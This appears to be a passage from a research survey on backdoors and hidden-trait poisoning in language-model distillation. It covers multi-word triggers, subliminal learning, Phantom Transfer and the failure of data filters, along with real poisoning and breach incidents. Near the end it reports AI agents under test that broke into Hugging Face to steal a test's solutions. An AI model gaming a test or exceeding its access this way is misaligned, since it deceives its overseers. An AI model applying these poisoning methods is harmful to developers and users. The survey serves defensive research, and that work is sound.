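De Muri and colleagues designed an attack whose trigger is made of several words. Each word is common in the prompts that developers use for distillation, but the words almost never all appear together, so the teacher's answers look normal during distillation.

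One of the trigger words often appears in the model's input, and this slightly changes the model's output probabilities. Suppose that an ordinary prompt gives a 0.01% chance of a reply that begins the way the attacker wants, and that each trigger word multiplies the odds by 27. One trigger word raises the chance to only about 0.27%, but all three together raise it to about 66%. The effects in a real network may not multiply exactly, but these made-up numbers show how three changes that are each hard to notice can combine into a working backdoor.

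A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can learn the small change from every prompt that contains one of the words. If it learns each word's effect, it may respond to the full trigger without having been trained on it. For a student trained on the teacher's text, the attacker's opening would appear in about one reply in 370, which would make it very hard to learn from.

To test this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. As they restored more examples, the student responded more strongly to the full trigger. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one trigger word, probably because these were by far the most common.

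### How strong is the new attack?

The main experiments used a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion. De Muri and colleagues assumed that the attacker could guess which public datasets a developer might use and choose the trigger words accordingly. The table shows how often students gave harmful answers when the trigger was present. The first row is a baseline for students of an unmodified teacher, measured without a trigger.

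| Datasets the attacker prepared for | Distilled on Alpaca | Distilled on ShareGPT (conversations) | Distilled on CodeAlpaca (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: clean teacher | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 13.8% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| All three | 16.9% | 59.9% | 36.9% |

The highest success rate, 59.9%, is more than six times the baseline. The same student gave harmful answers only 6.4% of the time without the trigger, so this is clearly a backdoor. But when the attacker prepared for Alpaca alone and the developer used Alpaca, the success rate was only 23.9%.

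The results are weaker still for datasets the attacker had not expected. With the trigger, students distilled on ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca gave harmful answers 7.8% and 8.9% of the time, compared with just over 2% without it. These higher rates were still no worse than those of students with a clean teacher. De Muri and colleagues reasonably count this as a successful transfer of the backdoor, but for a developer worried about harmful answers, the trigger only cancelled out the extra caution these students had learned from a teacher trained to refuse. Distillation on mathematics problems raised the baseline to 20%, so the 24.0% rate with the trigger is little evidence of a backdoor.

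In a second set of experiments, the backdoor made the model reply in French, which students of a clean teacher never did. When the developer used Alpaca, the dataset the attacker had prepared for, the student replied in French to 62.8% of prompts with the trigger and 1.9% of prompts without it. When the developer used datasets the attacker had not prepared for, the rates with the trigger were 50.2% for programming, 13.4% for conversations and 10.6% for mathematics. Using private prompts that an attacker cannot guess would probably help a developer, but the programming result shows that it does not guarantee protection.

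Whether the harmful backdoor transferred also depended on the models. When one Qwen 2.5 model was distilled into another, the student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger, but also to 45.3% of those without it, so distillation had mostly damaged its safety training. When Llama 2 was distilled into Mistral, a model from a different company, the figures were 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without, so the backdoor did not transfer. The French backdoor did transfer between these two models, at a rate of 68.6%. Safety training may make students more resistant to learning harmful answers than to learning a change of language.

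Even routine training decisions affected the backdoor's success. When De Muri and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the harmful backdoor's success rate from 22.9% to 48.2%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. A developer might well accept that loss without suspecting a backdoor. A revised version of *Pay Attention to the Triggers* also examines cases in which the backdoor fails to transfer.

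### Text compared with probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues compared the two kinds of distillation. Their backdoor made the teacher refuse harmless requests when the trigger appeared. Both methods used the same 3,000 prompts from Dolly, a public set of questions and instructions. Logit distillation used only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

One of their triggers was a group of common words, following De Muri and colleagues. The teachers refused at least 99% of the requests that contained this trigger. The table shows how often the students refused them.

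| Student | Before distillation | Output distillation | Logit distillation | Logit distillation, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 6.0% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, even though most of these results come from a single training run. With output distillation, students refused no more often than they had before training, except for a few extra refusals in one case.

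The larger student in each family inherited more of the backdoor. It also started from the same weights as the teacher, while the smaller one did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of shared weights. A backdoor can transfer without shared weights, as the French backdoor did from Llama 2 to Mistral.

The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, but the students' refusals never repeated it word for word. An automatic search for that sentence would have missed them all, so Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to recognise refusals. Its judgments matched human ones on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

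### A disagreement about rare triggers

Mansurov and colleagues also tested "BadMagic" and two five-digit numbers as triggers, which a developer would not expect in ordinary prompts. With logit distillation on Dolly, students refused between 6.5% and 46.0% of the requests containing these triggers. The larger Gemma student refused 41.5% of those containing "BadMagic". De Muri and colleagues had found a success rate of 0.7% for a backdoor with the same trigger word.

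De Muri and colleagues also trained their students on probabilities, so Mansurov and colleagues are mistaken in describing those earlier experiments as sequence-level distillation, another name for output distillation. The disagreement must therefore have another explanation. The "BadMagic" teacher in the earlier study obeyed its trigger only 23.3% of the time, compared with at least 98.5% for the later teachers. The studies also tested different behaviours, refusing and answering harmful requests. Most language models already refuse readily, while answering harmful requests goes against their safety training.

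The students may also have learned something broader than the trigger. Some gave the inserted word as the reason for refusing, for example that "BadMagic" was not valid in a database query. Others responded that they did not understand the question, which is reasonable when three unrelated words are scattered through it. These students may have learned to refuse any request that looks malformed. Mansurov and colleagues checked that the models answered the same requests without the trigger, but they report no test with odd words that had never been part of a trigger. Such a test would show how much of the 85.5% is due to a backdoor.

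A rare trigger does not guarantee that a backdoor will stay behind in the teacher when the student learns from probabilities. Common words still worked better in the tests on Dolly. On prompts that asked only for lists of numbers, where the trigger words would be out of place, the common-word trigger almost stopped working on the larger Gemma student, at 2.0%, while one of the five-digit triggers reached 35.0%. This fits the idea that a backdoor passes more easily when the prompts contain something similar to the trigger, although the other students showed no such clear pattern.

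### Benchmark knowledge passes through both

Some of what teachers learned still reached their students through output distillation. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on questions from two standard tests, then distilled them on Dolly prompts, which contained none of those questions. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the students' average score rose from 26.25% to 31.06% with both kinds of distillation.

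The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version used has only 198 four-option questions. Guessing would give 25%, and a single student's score could easily vary by three points through luck. The ARC-Challenge result is more convincing. The smaller Qwen student improved from 50.00% to 57.25% when it learned from the teacher's text and to 56.66% with the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher had not been trained on the test, the student's score fell slightly with both methods. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, perhaps because the larger one already scored 89%.

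The GPQA teacher was trained on the same questions later used to test its students, so any improvement in their scores amounts to indirect cheating and would mislead a developer. The ARC-Challenge teacher was trained on separate practice questions, so its students may simply have become better at this kind of test, which a developer might welcome.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast with backdoors to how widely each property affects the teacher. A backdoor changes the teacher's behaviour only when the trigger is present, so its responses to ordinary prompts seldom show it. Training on a benchmark seems to shift the teacher's choice of words slightly in many places. If a word's probability rises from 10% to 12% at thousands of points, the change will be detectable from the text alone. Students improved slightly even from lists of numbers, which connects this work to research on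 subliminal learning, where a model passes on traits through apparently unrelated text.

The evidence so far suggests that matching a teacher's probabilities can pass on both backdoors and broad changes, while training on its replies to ordinary prompts mainly passes on the broad changes. A developer who downloads a teacher from an unknown source can therefore reduce the risk of inheriting a dormant backdoor by training only on its text. The evidence for this precaution comes from small models and one kind of backdoor. It would not help if the prompts contained the full trigger, or if a hostile company were writing the replies.

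Mansurov and colleagues warn that a student trained without the teacher's probabilities may also lose some of the teacher's abilities. In their experiments, students trained on text gained as much on GPQA as students trained on probabilities, and slightly more on ARC-Challenge. But those gains measure only what a teacher had just learned from one test, and a developer usually wants a student to learn far more than that.

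## Can a teacher pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it?

Mansurov and colleagues found that student models could improve their benchmark scores slightly by training on replies made up only of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues had reported a stranger case in 2025, in a study *Nature* published in April 2026. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the model on them. The copy then favoured owls too. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

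### The owl experiment

The teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before each request. The request has nothing to do with animals, such as continuing a list of three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard any reply that contains more than numbers and separators, then train the student on the rest without showing it the system prompt. They then ask the student about its favourite animal.

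When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The preference also passed through computer code. In a more worrying experiment, the student of a teacher that tended to give harmful answers began to give them too, although the experimenters had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

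Cloud and colleagues also looked for a readable message in the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that language models could not identify the trait, either when asked to judge the data or when given it as examples in a prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so the signal must lie partly in their order.

### Why the models must share a starting point

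Subliminal learning occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three model families. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 that its own probabilities linked most strongly to a love of owls. The table shows how often the students then named owls.

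| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Choosing data to suit the student did not make up for using a different model as the teacher. Almost none of the preference for owls passed between model families, since untrained Qwen and Llama models already named owls about 1% of the time. When the teacher gave harmful answers, a Qwen student of a Qwen teacher also gave them 45.2% of the time, while no student of a different model did so more than 0.9% of the time. But a Llama student of a Llama teacher gave them only 0.8% of the time, so sharing a base model is not enough to pass on the trait.

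Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the pattern. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On any input, one of the teacher's output numbers now differs from the student's by about J·Δ, where J lists how strongly each weight affects that output. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

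step = η · (J·Δ) · J

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ, weight by weight, and add up the results. The total is η · (J·Δ)², which is never negative.

For example, suppose training changes the teacher's two weights by 0.3 and 0.4, and J is 2 and −1 for some unrelated input. The outputs then differ by 0.2. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.04 and −0.02. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is 0.04 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.004. This is positive, so overall the student has moved towards the teacher. If the two models had started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect that difference, and there would be no reason to expect the step to follow Δ.

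*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof's guarantee covers only the first training step, near the shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, and later ones may move the student in a different direction.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small classifier of handwritten digits, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up. The teacher has extra outputs that play no part in its training on digits. The student learns to match only these outputs, on images of random noise. It never sees a digit, a digit's label or the teacher's answers to the digit task. The student can still acquire some of the teacher's skill if both networks started from the same weights.

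### Where the signal is

An early explanation was that certain numbers and animals are entangled inside the model, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that the preference still passed to the student when they excluded such numbers from training. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, the small fraction of the text where teachers with different preferences would most likely write different things. After "412, 533," a teacher that favours owls might continue with a 6 and one that favours cats with a 7, while at most other points both would choose the same digit. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, leaving the divergence tokens out of training eliminates the effect.

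Divergence tokens show where in the text the signal is, but they do not explain how a digit leads to a preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the system prompt mostly pushes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a single direction:

v = average of (activations with the owl prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

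Adding such a direction to a model's activations is called steering. It changes what the model says about animals and also which numbers it writes, though the numbers have no meaningful connection to animals. A student can learn to reproduce these numbers by acquiring the same direction, which also gives it the preference for owls.

Blank and colleagues tested this by removing and adding the direction. When they removed it from a teacher that still had the system prompt, students trained on the teacher's numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire the preference from a teacher that had the direction added but no such prompt. Adding the learned direction to an untrained model also produced the trait, and undoing the change along that direction in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The direction therefore explains much of the effect, but not all.

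The theory also helped predict which animal preferences would pass to the student. Across 16 animals, the student tended to pick up the preferences that steering could produce in the model, and it picked up none of the four for which steering failed completely. The theory would also explain why the teacher and student must share a base model, since a different model would not link the same direction to the same numbers.

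Hadley and Gultepe disagree that students of prompted teachers learn a steering direction. They found that a student copies the direction if the experimenters steered its teacher, but not if they gave the teacher a system prompt. Hadley and Gultepe compared the student's changes with a direction derived from requests for information about the animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the system prompt itself. This difference in measurement may explain part of the disagreement, but it does not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a steering direction directly from a prompted teacher's numbers.

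They argue that the link between animals and numbers is essentially accidental. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. The noise should have obscured the link if it came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives.

Even when the link between a trait and the numbers is an accident of one model, a copy of that model can be used to detect the trait, which a person reading the numbers would miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that, given enough data, the system prompt the teacher received predicts its replies better than any other prompt. The paper's method uses the model that wrote the numbers to search for prompts that fit the data well. It found a prompt that named the right animal in 18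 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did.

### A fragile effect

Experiments on open models have mostly used LoRA, which trains weights added to the model. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the number of added weights. A preference for cats passed best with a small number, and a preference for eagles passed best with eight times as many. Neither passed when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no subliminal learning in three models when they trained all the weights. It is unclear how far this applies to the original GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

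The student's system prompt also mattered. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with an empty prompt. Its rate before training was 8.9%. Results for the same model also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while some of the Llama 3.1 students that Hadley and Gultepe trained chose the target animal almost every time.

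The number experiments are weak evidence that an attack on a developer would work in practice. The attacker would have to guess the developer's base model, and even then an ordinary training decision could cancel the effect.

### Preferences for related things

The student may not acquire exactly the teacher's preference. In October 2026, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much more likely each of the 30 became as the student's answer. They used the average of

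ln( probability after training / probability before training )

When a teacher favoured emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" rose by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Across all the experiments, the students' probabilities rose mainly for things similar to the teacher's favourite.

The teacher's own favourite gained the most in 222 of 900 cases. With 30 possible answers, chance would give 30 cases. The signal therefore favours the teacher's choice, but some other answer gained more in the remaining 678 cases, so a developer who tests a student for one suspected preference could easily miss the one that grew most.

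These results are also evidence against the strongest version of the noise explanation, in which the link between a preference and the numbers is completely arbitrary. Zhao and Zhong found that related traits often changed the teacher's numbers in similar ways, and that this similarity partly predicted which preferences the students gained. If the link were arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect preferences for emerald and green to have similar effects on the numbers. Steering predicted the students' gains somewhat better than this similarity did. All of their teachers and students shared a base model.

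### From numbers to ordinary replies

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that uses ordinary replies instead of numbers, which removes the need for a shared base model. It assumes that a developer wants to train a model to give concise answers and gets the training replies from an attacker. The prompts come from Alpaca, a public instruction set, and the attacker leaves them unchanged, so the attack fits the label-only threat model, with each whole reply as a label.

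The attacker gives the teacher a system prompt that makes it favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and asks for short answers. The attacker then discards every reply that matches any of about 100 word patterns linked to the target, or in which another language model detects any favourable sentiment. Typical remaining replies are a temperature conversion and a sentence rewritten in the passive voice.

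The teachers were Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1. The main students were GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The targets were Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism and the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country. Students trained on replies from an unbiased teacher almost never named the target. Students trained on a biased teacher's replies named it clearly more often in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, although GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data was ineffective.

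In another test, three more students trained on Gemma 3's replies. Reagan's share of the answers rose from zero to 96% in Qwen3 and 74% in Llama 3.1, but only to 6% in Gemma 4, which belongs to the teacher's family. For Catholicism, the figures were 12% in Qwen3, 40% in Llama 3.1 and 38% in Gemma 4. Sharing a family with the teacher evidently does not matter here in the way it does when students train on numbers.

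Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn the same faint associations between wording and subject from their training text. Some replies that their filter caught make this plausible. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, one reply listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party, and another began "Oh, love, how dreadful." Subtler traces of the same kind may well have got past the filter. If so, Phantom Transfer relies on very faint signs of the trait in the text, unlike the owl experiment, which relies on chance features of one model's weights.

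The attack was stronger when the training prompts were open-ended. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned replies to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for a student trained on as many replies to more constrained prompts.

The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned replies. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean replies worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for trigger phrases, but it fits the idea that clean examples counteract an attack when no unusual trigger separates them from the poisoned ones. In the main experiments, every reply in the dataset came from the biased teacher, so an attacker who supplies only a few percent of the replies would probably achieve much less.

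### Eleven attempts to clean the data

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven ways to clean the dataset before training. One removed 10% of the replies at random, as a baseline. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used a language model to find suspicious replies. Each pair included a realistic version and one that relied on inside knowledge of the attack. Another method had a different model paraphrase every reply. Four more looked for statistical outliers in numerical summaries of the examples. The last used a classifier trained on poisoned data for the same four targets, which no real developer would have.

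The table shows how often students of Gemma 3 named the target after three of these measures.

| Student | Target | 10% removed at random | Filter told about the attack | Every reply paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
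| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The word-frequency and language-model filters caught no more than 6% of the poisoned replies, about as many as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The same filters caught every example of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word, but they failed here because almost no individual reply looked suspicious. The specially trained classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

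Paraphrasing lowered the rate from 58% to 36% on average over the eight rows, which is a bigger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they describe even the best reductions as marginal. But 36% is far from safe, because an unpoisoned student scores near zero. The individual figures are rough because each is based on about 50 questions, so the apparent rise for the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 Mini may be due to chance.

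The paper acknowledges that the cost of training limited its tests of statistical significance, that it covers only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of short replies, and that it did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot what the automated filters missed. The measured harm is also mild, because naming a favourite president is much less harmful than acting on his behalf.

### A visible bias that grows

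An attacker may not need to hide the trait so carefully. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that begins with the teacher's training data. A few of the contractors who write example conversations for the teacher slip in replies that promote an invented shop called Gibble. The developer then distils the teacher into a student, using prompts the attacker does not control.

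The teacher was a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, and the student had 2 billion. The attacker supplied 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples. On the kinds of task later used for distillation, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its replies and the student in 73.6%. On tasks that neither had trained on, the rate was 5.6% for the teacher and 33.4% for the student.

In a narrower version, all 25 poisoned examples concerned one task, summarising product reviews. The teacher then advertised the shop in 69.4% of its summaries and the student in 76.9%, and neither did so on other tasks. This increase, which the abstract highlights, may be chance, because results varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between runs. The increase on unseen tasks in the broader version is much too large to be chance.

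Some growth is to be expected given what each model trained on. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained the advertisement. If the teacher then put it in about 69% of its replies to the developer's 5,000 prompts, the student trained on roughly 3,500 advertisements and could easily have learned to advertise more widely than its teacher.

This bias is visible in the text, unlike the preference for owls. A developer who read a handful of the teacher's replies would probably notice that the same unknown shop kept appearing. But automatic checks might not help. Chaudhari and colleagues report that filters for unnatural text, bias detectors and language-model reviewers all failed to catch the attack. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on a general knowledge test.

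### Why a password can pass through text after all

Draganov and colleagues also built a version of Phantom Transfer with a trigger. Student models trained only on text favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan. This seems to contradict Mansurov and colleagues' finding that backdoors hardly pass through a teacher's written replies.

The two results are compatible because the attackers control different things. In the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, and in those by De Muri and colleagues on ordinary backdoors, the attacker controls only the teacher. The developer's prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the student's training data contains no example of the planted behaviour.

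In the triggered Phantom Transfer attack, the attacker has a model told to favour Reagan rewrite the prompts, then has a model told to favour Catholicism answer them. The attacker filters out open references to both and mixes 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The student is therefore trained on many prompts that faintly favour Reagan, each followed by a reply that faintly favours Catholicism. It learns a new backdoor from this poisoned data, much as a BadNets classifier does, rather than inheriting a dormant one from the teacher.

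| Attack | Who sets the prompts | What the student trains on | Does it pass through text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor in the teacher | The developer | Normal replies | Hardly |
| Advertisement for Gibble | The developer | Replies that openly contain the bias | Yes |
| Phantom Transfer | A public dataset | Replies that all come from a biased teacher | Yes |
| Phantom Transfer with a trigger | The attacker rewrites half of them | Hints of the trigger paired with hints of the target | Yes |

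The triggered attack therefore falls outside the label-only threat model, and a developer who writes the prompts and keeps the originals would block the version that Draganov and colleagues tested. A hostile company that hosts the teacher might get around this by leaving the prompts alone and switching on the hidden preference only when a prompt already touches on American politics, much as RankPoison used questions that already contained the word "How". Draganov and colleagues did not try this, so it is unknown whether ordinary prompts would provide enough examples.

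## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

The backdoors and hidden preferences described so far were all planted by researchers in their own experiments. Attackers have certainly fed false labels to working systems outside the laboratory, and the clearest case is Gmail's spam filter. But there is no confirmed public case of anyone using false labels or a teacher model's outputs to plant a backdoor in a deployed model.

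### False reports to Gmail

When a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", the report can become a label for training the filter. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein described how some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein worked on Google's defences, so his account is first-hand, but nobody outside Google has confirmed it.

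The spammers wanted to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail, which Bursztein calls model skewing. They needed no trigger because they wanted ordinary spam to get through. They may also have written the messages they reported, which would give them more control than the label-only threat model allows. Bursztein confirms the attempts but does not say whether any of them weakened the filter.

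He recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. He also suggests comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring it to classify a curated set of examples correctly before launch. The last two checks can catch this attack because a skewed filter makes more mistakes on ordinary spam, but they would probably miss a backdoor.

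Per-account limits also encourage attackers to get more accounts. Suppose spammers send 50,000 false reports from 1,000 accounts. If Google counts only five reports per account, 5,000 still reach the training data, and the spammers need 10,000 accounts to get all 50,000 through. According to Bursztein, black-market forums routinely sell accounts and IP addresses, and limits of this kind are a major reason for the trade. He is writing about online accounts in general, not annotators' accounts, but a bought annotator account could be particularly useful to an attacker because it might come with the previous owner's record of good work.

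Some people manipulate feedback without being paid. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. A model trained on those ratings would have learned from false labels, but there is no sign that the users meant to poison a model.

### Antivirus companies that copied their rivals

Antivirus software labels files as harmless or malicious. If one company copies another's labels without checking the files, the process resembles distillation from a teacher model, even if the copied labels only go into a list. A company can test for this by publicly labeling a harmless file as malicious and seeing which competitors repeat the label.

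Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the Russian companies Kaspersky Lab and Dr.Web had each experimented with ways to expose rivals that blindly accepted shared malware information. The report drew on interviews with Dr.Web's chief executive. These experiments are an early example of companies checking whether others were using their labels without doing their own analysis.

Two former Kaspersky employees made a much more serious allegation when they spoke anonymously to Reuters in 2015. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said the company had spent years tricking competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of their products supposedly deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The former employees said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had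 ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals he thought were copying his software.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Eugene Kaspersky also said his company had been a victim of this kind of attack, according to Krebs on Security. Kaspersky's responsibility remains an allegation, but the evidence that somebody was causing false positives is better, because AVG and Microsoft had noticed a campaign earlier without naming a culprit, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*.

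The alleged method also differs from label poisoning because the attacker supplies a deceptive file and the victim's own system produces the false label. The former employees said staff had reverse-engineered rivals' detection software to learn how to make it flag good files. If the victim then trains on such a file, the attack is closer to what NIST calls clean-label poisoning.

The same distinction applies to a case involving VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to scan. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at McAfee, another antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived within a short time, according to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS entry. According to the AI vulnerability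 database AVID (2023), someone had used a code-rewriting tool called metame to produce variants of one original file. Some variants would not run but were still classified as the same ransomware.

An unidentified person or group therefore altered files in a way that could have contaminated training data. The uploads do not show that anyone falsified a label directly or that any company's detector became less accurate. MITRE's definition of training-data poisoning, in *Poison Training Data*, covers changes to either the data or the labels, so a case in its catalogue may not involve label poisoning.

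### Paid nonsense and editable files

Labelling firms have had serious quality problems without any known attack. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about a Scale AI project to help train Google's AI systems. The contributors were supposed to be experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 some of them flooded the project with what the documents call spam, and in many cases they were still paid. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

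These contractors were apparently trying to get paid for little work rather than to control a model. Still, a firm that pays for gibberish is unlikely to catch a backdoor attacker who submits good work most of the time. The documents do not show how much of the spam reached Google's training data.

Scale AI also left project documents open to outsiders. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises a *Business Insider* investigation of 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, from projects for major clients. The files included training data and internal instructions. Anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable.

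An attacker who could edit the annotators' instructions would have a particularly efficient way to poison labels. For example, the attacker could change a rule so that annotators prefer answers recommending a particular product. Every honest annotator who followed the rule would give the same false label, so asking five people instead of one would not help. Gold questions would not catch the change either if someone wrote the gold answers from the altered instructions. There is no evidence that anyone did this at Scale AI.

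### Break-ins at data and hosting companies

In April 2026, Mercor, whose contractors write and grade training data, confirmed a security breach. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traces it to malicious code that the hacking group TeamPCP planted in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services. Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach exposed some customers' datasets. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

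None of this indicates that the attackers changed any labels, but stolen data could help with a later attack. FLIP requires the attacker to know the training images. Phantom Transfer and the multi-word backdoors depend on knowing or guessing the developer's prompts, so private prompts offer less protection once someone has stolen them.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face raised the question of tampering more directly, because many developers download models and datasets from its website. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI had been testing for their hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

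Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a reason to believe this. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and concluded that the agents were trying to cheat in their test by stealing its solutions, which required reading files rather than changing them.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), an independent analysis of the companies' statements, notes that the agents had obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software changes had shipped and that none of the machines it examined had written to its database. These findings are reassuring about this intrusion, but the access might have been enough for an attacker to try altering a few labels.

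Such findings can also change as an investigation continues. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts hundreds of models for customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It first said that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It later said that the attackers had reached datasets and incomplete models belonging to a limited number of customers, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the attackers behind the first breach as a financially motivated criminal group. Again, the reports describe theft and unauthorised use of computers, not altered training data.

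### Distillation without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

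Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has not published the underlying logs, and Fortune (2026) reported its claims as allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest model outputs. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to the use of fraudulent accounts and to breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

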